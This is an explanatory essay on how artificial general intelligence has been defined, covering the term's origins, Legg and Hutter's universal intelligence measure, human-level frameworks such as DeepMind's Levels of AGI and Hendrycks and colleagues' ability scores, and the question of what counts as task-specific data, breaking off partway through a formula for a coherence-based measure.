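# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and the condition "without task-specific data"

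## Where the term came from and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means machine intelligence that works across many kinds of task, as human intelligence does, instead of serving one purpose such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Several companies have made it their stated goal, and researchers, executives and governments argue over how near it is, but they do not agree on what it is. Some define AGI by the range of tasks a system can do, others by comparison with human performance, the paid work it could take over, or how well it learns things that nobody prepared it for. The same system can qualify under one definition and fail another, so a claim that AGI has arrived, or is ten years off, means little unless the speaker says which definition they are using.

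Popular descriptions of AGI often include the requirement that it handle an unfamiliar task without anyone first collecting data for that task. This requirement is particularly hard to define because developers now train systems on so much data before anyone gives them a task.

### A general aim, then single-task machines

The goal of building a machine with general intelligence is older than the term "artificial general intelligence". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy et al. (1955) called for a two-month, ten-man study of the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, including learning. They wanted machines that would use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and "improve themselves".

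An early attempt was the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. It broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until each could be handled by a simple rule of thumb. This worked for puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg, and for sums with letters in place of digits. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, object that these "are not really general problems", because the program did no learning.

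In their *Introduction* to a volume on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel write that the General Problem Solver and, later, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project missed their original goals, and that mainstream researchers grew wary of large ambitions and turned to one domain at a time. Some researchers welcomed the change because it replaced intuition with theorems and experimental evidence. Wang and Goertzel think this rigour had a serious drawback, because results about narrow domains accumulated without any clear progress toward a general-purpose system.

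Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, called the products of this turn "performance programs", meaning programs with highly specialised competence in a limited area. One such system, IBM's Deep Blue, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov two years later but could not have played draughts. Researchers came to call these systems narrow AI, since they are competent only at the task or few tasks they were built or trained for. Nilsson expected a swing back toward programs with general, humanlike competence, which would use the specialised programs as tools, much as people do.

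### One name, coined twice

Gubrud (1997) used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where he argued that self-replicating factories, or a military industry that AI ran without human help, would make a confrontation between equal powers unstable. He meant AI systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and fit for almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

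Gubrud was mainly concerned with whether such systems could replace human brains in work ranging from running a mine to planning a battle. He wrote that they need not resemble a brain or be conscious. Yet the middle clause of his definition is about acquiring knowledge, which is a separate requirement, since a machine built with all the knowledge it needed could run the mine without acquiring any more. Gubrud did not say which requirement he would keep if a machine met only one, and in 1997 he had little reason to. He did notice that a human expert needs a twenty-year education, whereas the owners of a finished machine could copy it without having to educate each copy.

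Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin did not know of this paper when they were looking for a title for a book on ambitious AI projects around 2002. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that the working title was "Real AI", which he judged too controversial. As he explained to Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the name, but he preferred it to "strong AI", the term futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. He objected that "strong AI" implied other AI was weak, even though Deep Blue was strong at chess, and that philosophers already used the term for a thesis about whether machines have minds. The new name also recalled the "g factor", the general intelligence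 that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

*Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) came out at the end of 2006 with a 2007 copyright. Goertzel and Pennachin wrote in the preface that the work they had collected had never had a name, and they chose to "christen it" AGI. Someone later pointed Goertzel to Gubrud's article. A 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, and a yearly conference from 2008 spread the term among researchers. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that many of them had been hiding an interest in general intelligence to protect their reputations.

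He also said that he had wanted to keep the goal separate from any particular approach, and to run the conferences as an intellectual free-for-all. Wang and Goertzel treat the precise definition of AGI as part of what the field studies. In their view, a shared intuition about how their work differs from narrow AI unites the field's members.

Pennachin and Goertzel gave learning a larger place than Gubrud had. They hold that only a system capable of learning can be intelligent, and they stress learning that is autonomous and builds on earlier learning. They want an AGI to be able, among other things, to solve problems without being restricted to one domain, as a human can, and to get better at new types of problem as it gains experience with them. So by 2007 the term already carried two ideas, a machine that can stand in for people and a machine that can learn what it does not yet know, and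 today it may mean either.

### How developers train a model and how people use it

Much of the quarrel over definitions turns on how developers prepare present-day systems, and it is difficult to follow without some vocabulary.

A task is a piece of work with some way of telling good results from bad, such as translating a sentence, winning a game of chess, or sorting customer reviews into praise and complaint. A dataset is a collection of examples, such as ten thousand reviews that people have already sorted. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the model, a developer runs an example through it, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and uses an algorithm to adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. The developer stops after many such steps, and the weights then normally stay fixed while people use the model.

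For a long time, developers usually trained a separate model for each task, on a dataset made for that task. A company that wanted its reviews sorted paid people to sort some by hand, then trained a model on them that could do nothing else. If a task has clear rules and a clear result, as a board game does, the developer doesn't need to collect examples and can let the program practise. The program's own games are then its data, and wins and losses replace the right answers that people would otherwise supply.

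Developers of language models start instead with pretraining, in which they train the model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in very large amounts of text that nobody chose for one task. A model that predicts well has learned grammar and many facts. It has also learned something about how people carry out tasks in writing, because the text includes translations, solved exercises and annotated chess games. A developer may then fine-tune the model by training it further, often on data for a single task, which changes its weights again.

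A user can also have a pretrained model do a task without changing its weights, by writing a prompt, the text the model responds to. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, such as "say whether this review is praise or a complaint". A few-shot prompt also contains a few worked examples, perhaps five reviews with their labels, followed by the review to be classified. Researchers compare models using a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule.

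Task-specific data here means examples, demonstrations or practice that someone collects or generates to make a system good at one task. It includes the ten thousand sorted reviews and the millions of games that a chess program plays against itself to improve, although no human supplied those games. It does not include an encyclopaedia that happens to be in the pretraining text. "The condition" is short for the requirement that a system handle unfamiliar tasks without task-specific data.

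### Four questions

A definition of AGI has to settle which tasks the system must manage, how well it must do them, whom it is compared with, and what preparation it is allowed. Leaving one of these unstated still settles it, usually in the most permissive way.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) collects well-known definitions in a table, and their gaps are easy to find. It quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who describes a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". This roughly settles which tasks count, since "cognitive" excludes physical work such as plumbing, but it leaves open which humans the system is compared with. That choice affects whether the system must be able to prove new theorems, which some humans can do but a typical human can't.

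OpenAI's charter, also in the table, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition covers work that someone would pay for and requires better-than-human performance at most of it. But it leaves open which humans the system has to outperform. A system that is better at bookkeeping than an untrained person may still be much worse than a bookkeeper.

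Neither Hassabis's definition nor the charter's covers how a system may be prepared. Read literally, both would count as AGI a system whose developers had gathered a separate dataset for every occupation in the economy and trained it on each. Some people would accept that because the system does the work. Others would say that it is a collection of narrow AIs and that calling it "general" defeats the purpose of the word. The condition "without task-specific data" is one strict answer to the question of how a system may be prepared.

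### Doing and learning to do

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, map the definitions along two axes. One runs from AI that can do tasks "out of the box" to AI that can learn to do them. The other is scope, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They see three clusters: "adaptive generalists", which are definitions about learning and generalising in open-ended environments; "cognitive mirrors", which require the breadth of the human mind; and "economic engines", which require practical and economic value.

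They prefer definitions based on learning, largely because learning is easier to measure. They argue that testing a definition based on doing would require checking the system against an ever-expanding list of tasks, whereas learning has an obvious measure in how quickly a system picks up a new task. Their own proposal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The advantage in measurement seems real but smaller than they claim, because a tester still has to choose the tasks to be learned and make sure they are new to the system. They also don't specify what makes a task useful.

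They mention a possible third axis, for subjective experience, but set it aside because it can't be tested. Earlier writers had disagreed about this. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote of a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings, while Gubrud required nothing that was not strictly relevant to the job. None of the definitions in Goldfeder and colleagues' table mentions experience.

This map has no axis for two of the four questions, how well and compared with whom. The phrase "out of the box" also needs care, because whether an ability counts as doing or as learning depends on when the observer starts observing. A language model that sorts reviews from instructions alone has already been pretrained on an enormous body of text, and an adult who can drive to work once took lessons.

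Still, the distinction is one that people rarely draw when they talk about human intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues separate two things that people mean when they call it general. One is that an average educated person can already do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving about, reasoning abstractly and making sense of what she sees. The other is that human intelligence can specialise in medicine, plumbing or chess with years of practice. (They deny that either makes humans truly general.) People have both abilities, so there is little need to ask which one "intelligent" refers to, but a machine can have one without the other.

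### Five test cases

Five cases, four of them machines and one a person, will serve to try out every definition.

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. It became stronger than the best earlier programs. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the learning method covers all three games but each trained network plays only one. Anyone judging how general AlphaZero is has to say whether the system is the learning method or a single trained network.

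OpenAI published the language model GPT-3 in 2020. After pretraining, it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic from a prompt with no examples (zero-shot) or a few (few-shot), though often less well than models trained for those tasks. OpenAI presented it partly as an alternative to collecting a dataset for every task.

The bundle of specialists is an imaginary but plausible system made up of many models, each trained for one task, and a dispatcher, a program that reads each request and passes it to the right specialist. To the user, it looks like a single system that can do many things. It fails at any task for which it has no specialist, until somebody collects the data and trains one. According to Wang and Goertzel, most AGI researchers believe that bundling special-purpose systems cannot produce general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues want developers to build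 the strongest specialists they can and combine them where necessary, even if the result is not general. They also point out that some large models already route each query to specialised subsets of their own weights, which makes the distinction between a bundle and a single model less sharp than it looks.

An ordinary adult can learn most jobs, though she can currently do only a few. She could not draft a contract, wire a house or read a medical scan tomorrow, but with a few months or years of training she could probably do any one of these passably. Her case is a check on definitions of general intelligence, because any definition that excludes her needs to be justified.

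OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Like GPT-3, it takes on tasks that users describe in words, but these tasks are far more varied and difficult, and people already dispute whether it is AGI. It is also the hardest of the five to judge on preparation, because outsiders cannot inspect what went into its training, whereas AlphaZero's developers could say exactly what it practised. When Astra does well at a task that looks new, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the task was new to Astra.

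## What "general" means

"General" can describe a matter of degree or a standard that a system either meets or misses. AlphaZero is more general than Deep Blue, because its learning method masters three games and Deep Blue played one, but few people would conclude that AlphaZero is a general intelligence. Writers on AGI have used two standards. The universal standard requires a system to do well in every environment that a computer could simulate, while the human standard requires it to do well across the tasks that humans do. Some of the argument over whether AGI is possible comes from people who have one standard in mind and attack the other.

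### Every computable environment

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, worked out the universal standard with Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence, looked for what the definitions had in common, and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

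At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Rewards take the place of a goal explained in words because they also work on agents without language, such as dogs. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward when it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

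An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in each environment, weighted by how simple the environment is and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. This includes reward collected while the agent is still learning which environment it is in, so quick learners tend to score higher.

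K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity.

Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight, so some must count more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. In an IQ test question that gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. They argue that preferring the simpler pattern is part of being intelligent, so a measure of intelligence should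 reward it on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link they draw between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, without which their weights are one choice among many.

The choice matters a good deal. Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 and weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. Agent A scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one, for a total of 0.9/8, or about 0.113. Agent B scores 0.5 in the simple environment and 1 in the complex one, for a total of 0.0625 plus 0.001, or about 0.063. B copes with both environments, yet its total is little more than half of A's. Raising an agent's score in the simple environment by 0.01 adds more to its total than raising its score in the complex one from 0 to 1.

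Deep Blue therefore scores very low. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it carries little weight, and Deep Blue would score almost nothing in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded after which observations. They do not know how a human would rank. People should manage very simple environments, but much of the brain is set up for signals from human senses, and Legg and Hutter suspect that a human might not score high compared with some learning algorithms.

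### What the formula leaves open

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can at best approach the value in the limit, and acknowledge that it does not straightforwardly yield a practical test. An approximate test would run the agent in a sample of environments and replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure, such as one that also counts a program's running time.

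Legg and Hutter don't think this counts against the definition. They compare it with the definition of randomness. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but if mathematicians defined "random" as passing a fixed set of checks, someone could construct an orderly sequence that passed them all. They would rather keep the strict definition and improve the tests. The same reasoning is an argument against defining AGI as a score on a particular benchmark.

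The dependence on a reference machine is harder to justify. A program's length depends on its language, and Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing the machine changes complexities by at most the translator's length. Even a small change can matter, because ten extra bits divide a weight by 1,024. If the two environments in the example swapped complexities on another machine, B would score about 0.125 and A about 0.001. Legg and Hutter accept that the ranking of agents can change in this way. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple, but they know of no elegant way to choose the right machine.

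The formula also doesn't restrict how an agent acquires its abilities. Legg and Hutter accept that an impossibly large table of precomputed answers would count as highly intelligent if it scored well, and they refuse to limit computing resources in the definition. Goldfeder and colleagues complain that the definition emphasises ability over adaptability. This seems unfair, because an agent enters each environment without knowing which one it is, and must work that out and adapt to score well.

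### The argument that nothing is general

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the universal standard as unattainable and also deny that humans are general. They begin with Wolpert and Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorem. Under this theorem, no learning method is better than any other on average across all possible problems, weighted equally.

For example, suppose a program has seen the digits 1, 1, 1 and has to predict whether the next is 0 or 1. If every sequence is equally likely, half of the sequences that begin this way continue with 1 and half with 0. A program that predicts the pattern will continue is therefore right half the time, the same as one that predicts it will break or one that guesses at random.

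The theorem's conclusion depends on giving every problem equal weight. Experience is plainly useful in the real world, and it would not be if equal weights described that world. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their weights, which favour simple environments, though they allow that some other theorem might limit the agents that a real computer can run. The theorem still shows that a learner needs assumptions that suit the problems it will meet. No system can be the best at every conceivable problem, but the theorem does not prevent a system from doing well at nearly every problem that has some regularity.

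The next premise is that resources are finite. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, and a specialist that puts all its energy into one task will outperform it on that task. Goldfeder and colleagues point to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, and doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match it.

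This arithmetic works only if effort spent on one task is wasted on the others. A child who learns to read also gets better at history and at following recipes. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but add that it can do harm when they compete for the same weights. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger, and the answer may differ from task to task. A system could also do worse than a specialist at every task and still be good enough at all of them to be called general.

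The last premise is that humans, who look like an obvious counterexample, are specialised too. Evolution equipped people to survive in the physical world, so walking and seeing feel easy to them but are hard for machines, while the reverse is true of chess. Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever. He is not good at chess compared with the best programs, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. They conclude that he is good only by human standards, and that people overlook this because they judge by those standards themselves.

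The chess example shows less than Goldfeder and colleagues want it to, because it concerns how well humans play, while the dispute is about how many different things humans can learn. Chess is some fifteen centuries old, so natural selection did not prepare anyone for it, yet people learned it and then wrote programs that play it better than they do. Better evidence would be a useful task that humans could not do at all, however much they trained. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which many animals do far better than people, but some blind people learn to judge distances from the echoes of their tongue clicks.

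### General or universal

The quarrel became public in December 2025. LeCun dismissed the concept of general intelligence on a podcast, and Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Analytics Insight's *AGI Debate Heats Up as Hassabis LeCun Clash and Musk Weigh In* quotes his argument that a general system has an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large pretrained models both qualify, because both are approximately Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation that any computer can.

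Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two, since they think humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines. Even if brains are, they argue, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

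A rule that turns thirty yes-or-no facts into one yes-or-no answer has to cover about a billion combinations of facts. Almost all such rules follow no pattern, so the only way to apply one is to store the billion answers, which humans cannot do. The overwhelming majority of possible problems are rules like these, so they make up most of those blind spots, but humans lose little by being unable to apply them. The stronger part of Goldfeder and colleagues' case is that some tasks outside human reach are useful, such as finding patterns in data with thousands of dimensions.

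Neither side offers a standard that could distinguish one system from another. Given unlimited memory and time, an old laptop can also run any computation, so being roughly a Turing machine cannot be what makes a brain general. Hassabis would need to specify how much a system must learn from how much data, because "enough" is too vague. If generality is instead measured against every possible function, a person, GPT-6 Astra and a thermostat all cover almost none of them, so none would count as general. A usable standard has to specify a set of tasks and realistic limits on resources.

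### General relative to which tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a distribution (how likely each task is to come up), a measure of success, and a budget for resources such as computing, memory and practice. Any claim that a system is an AGI has to specify all four.

Changing only the distribution of tasks can change whether a system counts as general. Suppose an assistant succeeds at 95% of translation jobs and 40% of plumbing diagnoses. If nine jobs in ten are translations, it succeeds at 89.5% of all jobs. If nine in ten are plumbing diagnoses, it succeeds at 45.5%. Majumdar's proof uses the extreme case, putting all the weight first on a task the agent does well and then on one it does badly.

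Any average over tasks depends on how the tasks are weighted. This is a minor mathematical point, but making the weights explicit is useful because it shows that the universal and human standards differ mainly in how they weight tasks. Legg and Hutter give simpler tasks more weight, while the human standard weights tasks by whether people do them.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a system lose its status as an AGI, but his theorem supports a weaker claim. If a definition lets a system fail at 5% of tasks, the theorem guarantees a loss of status only when more than 5% of the weight moves onto tasks that the system fails. A smaller shift could be enough for a system already close to the limit, but not for one well below it.

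Besides breadth, his definition requires transfer, meaning that experience with earlier tasks must improve a system's results on new ones. He includes this to rule out what he calls a "bag of independent skills". The definition also requires that a system able to do two tasks separately can usually do them in combination without needing vastly more resources.

People who define "general" by human ability seldom specify a distribution of tasks, and they often don't say which humans they mean. A system that matched one versatile person would cover far fewer tasks than one that matched everyone.

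Goldfeder and colleagues object that any standard tied to humans is inconsistent, because the word "general" is then applied to a limited range. Their proposed replacement for AGI drops the word. But in ordinary usage something can be general and still have limits, as a general hospital does not treat every disease. They make a stronger point when they warn that a field that mistakes the human range for the whole range may aim too low and neglect useful work that no human can do.

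### Degrees of generality

Generality can also be treated as a matter of degree rather than a single threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels above zero. At G.1 an agent masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer its skill even to closely related tasks. At G.2 it masters a set of related tasks, such as board games. At G.3 it works in several domains that require different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work. G.4 covers the majority of human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers all of them.

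Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the generality of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, at G.1 and that of Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, since driving involves several related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model that could also operate a computer, both get G.3. Autonomy, effect on the world and the complexity of an agent's goals have separate scales, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on all three. Separating these from generality is useful because people easily mistake a more capable or more independent system for a more general one. Waymo's car, for example, scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on those three scales but lower on generality.

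The levels are coarse, though, and they depend on performance as well as breadth. G.1 and G.2 require mastery, while G.3 requires only that the agent "operate successfully", so a system can move from G.2 to G.3 by doing more things less well. *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework on which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel build, grades breadth and performance separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also give no list of domains, so nobody can check whether a system has reached the majority that G.4 requires. The top of the scale is the full range of human cognitive work, so it is vague in the same way as the human standard.

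### The five cases

No finite system does well in every computable environment, so the table's entries for the universal standard are only rough guesses at each system's score on Legg and Hutter's measure. The levels apply Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale to systems they did not rate.

| Case | Universal standard | Human standard | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Very low for one trained network, somewhat higher for the learning method | Fails | G.1 for one network, G.2 for the method |
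| GPT-3 | Unknown, probably above Deep Blue | Fails | G.3 |
| Bundle of specialists | Low, unless many specialists handle simple environments | Passes with a specialist for every task | Up to G.5 |
| Ordinary adult | Unknown | Fails on what she can do now, comes closer on what she could learn | G.3 now, perhaps G.4 with training |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Fails if physical work counts, otherwise open to dispute | At least G.3 |

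AlphaZero's method ranks above its trained networks because it can learn a new game, but it needs the rules at the start, and in most environments the rules are not given. GPT-3 can pick up a simple pattern from examples in its prompt, which Deep Blue could not do, but it can use only as much experience as fits in the prompt. Astra's level is uncertain because there is no list of domains. Its range is clearly wider than GPT-3's, but the scale has no finer step to show the difference.

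With enough specialists, the bundle meets the human standard and reaches the top level, because neither depends on how a system was prepared. Majumdar's definition would exclude it for lack of transfer, since adding a specialist in tax law does not improve its translations. Breadth alone does not exclude the bundle, so anyone who thinks it is not really general has to add a requirement such as transfer.

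An individual adult comes close to the human standard only if "can do" includes "could learn to do", and even then she could not learn everything in one lifetime.

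## Human-level performance

"Human-level" is a vague standard, though it looks easier to apply than the universal one because a tester can give people and machines the same tasks and compare the results. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. Even after settling these questions, a tester has to combine the results from many tasks into one verdict, and one reasonable method can put a system halfway to AGI while another puts the same system nowhere near it.

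### Which people and which tasks

The median adult cannot translate Finnish into Portuguese, so a system that gets a tenth of the sentences right does better. The median adult who knows both languages is a much higher standard, and the best professional translator is higher still. If the tester compares the system with the best person at each task, no individual human could pass. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes in its table a definition that comes close to this, requiring an AI to perform all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans".

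A comparison with human performance can give a result as definite as an exam mark once a tester has chosen a sample of people and a list of tasks. Majumdar goes too far when he argues that "human-level" is only a sociological comparison and cannot define AGI because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. But he is right that these differences matter, since they mean somebody has to choose the people and the tasks.

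Most definitions leave out physical work. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reviewed nine definitions in *Position* and found an exception. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests, one of which is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Morris and colleagues think physical skill makes a system more general but should not be required. They observe that robots lag behind other AI, but that is a fact about engineering and does not help define intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, leave out physical work for a better reason, because they want to measure a mind and not the quality of its motors and sensors.

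### The Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues propose a grid called the Levels of AGI, which they filled in with examples in 2023. Its rows grade performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and its two columns separate narrow systems from general ones.

| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
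| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None |

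From Level 2 up, a system is compared with adults who have the skill in question. Its English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Likewise, writing Finnish better than people who know no Finnish would not count.

A system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. Suppose there are ten tasks and "most" means eight. System A is at the 55th percentile on eight of them and useless at the other two. System B is at the 99th percentile on four and the 40th on six. A is Competent because its two failures don't count. B is only Emerging because its best eight tasks include four at the 40th percentile, even though its average percentile is about 64 and A's is 44.

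Morris and colleagues rated the language models of September 2023 as Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy. They therefore placed the models overall at Level 1, "Emerging AGI".

People who agree about what a model can do can still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they place AGI at different levels of the grid. Morris and colleagues match Legg's description of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, to Level 2, and the definition in OpenAI's charter to Level 4. The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI, which in these terms meant Level 1.

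Morris and colleagues consider only what a system can do, regardless of how it came to do it, so they treat learning new skills as another task to be good at. The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones, which involve managing one's own thinking. These include learning, knowing when to ask for help, and working out what other people know or want. They argue that learning should be included because developers cannot prepare a system for every possible use.

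It is unclear how much difference it makes to include learning among the tasks, since a system could fail at learning and still do well on most of a list of several hundred. Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites" for generality, but later leave open whether a system must pass any particular task to count as general. The bundle of specialists would count as general only if learning were optional.

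They also don't list the tasks or give a figure for "most", though they expect the share to be very high but below 100%, because individual people's abilities are uneven too. No list could cover everything a sufficiently general system can do, so they propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a different objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. A system that does well at a third of human cognitive tasks fits neither column well, and their proposed five-step scale of generality is meant to accommodate it.

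### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues provide the list that the Levels lack. They say an AGI must match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill in each. The comparison is with one such adult, not with the combined expertise of all well-educated adults. They call this "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and they do not claim that their score predicts how many jobs a system could take over.

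They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests, to break the adult's abilities into parts. Psychologists developed it by giving many people many different tests and looking for scores that tend to rise and fall together, which is evidence of a shared ability. The theory arranges these abilities in a hierarchy, with dozens of narrow ones such as spatial scanning at the bottom, fewer broad ones such as visual processing above them, and general intelligence at the top.

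Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities for machines and give each a maximum of 10 percentage points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory (holding information in mind) | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
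| Retrieving long-term memories without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed on simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The most striking result is that both models scored zero for storing memories, meaning that neither did so to any appreciable extent. The test questions cover things people recall all the time, such as the name of somebody they met yesterday or the ending of a draft novel that a friend showed them the day before. How much this failure matters, and whether keeping notes outside the weights would fix it, is a separate debate about learning after deployment.

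The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores for only these two models, so the 57% describes a system from 2025 and doesn't indicate how newer ones would do. The test is also hard to rerun, because it specifies many small tasks and people have to judge by hand whether a system can do them.

The equal weights are meant to reward breadth, but under them GPT-5 loses seven points on speed, which covers things like reaction time and moving a pointer, and only three on reasoning. Someone who cares about scientific discovery would hardly consider the gap in speed more important.

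More fundamentally, tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that psychologists' tests might not be valid for computers. A short test is informative about a person because people who do well in one area tend to do at least decently in others. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and nothing for storing memories, a combination that would be very rare in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by testing many narrow abilities separately, without assuming that a result on one predicts the others.

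### What an average hides

Researchers call such profiles "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of high competence next to areas of high error, and traces the idea to a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants. AI help considerably improved the consultants' results on some realistic tasks and worsened them on others that looked similar. The weak areas can be hard to identify in advance, and small changes in how a user phrases a request can turn success into failure.

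An average score can hide a complete failure in one domain. A system that scores 60 in all ten domains averages 60, and a system that scores 66.7 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth also averages about 60. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 60 for the first system and 0 for the second, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. The choice between the average and the geometric mean depends on whether a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another.

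Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that it often can't, because abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and a complex system is often only as good as its weakest part. His measure is built from the generalised mean of the n domain scores s₁ to sₙ:

AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

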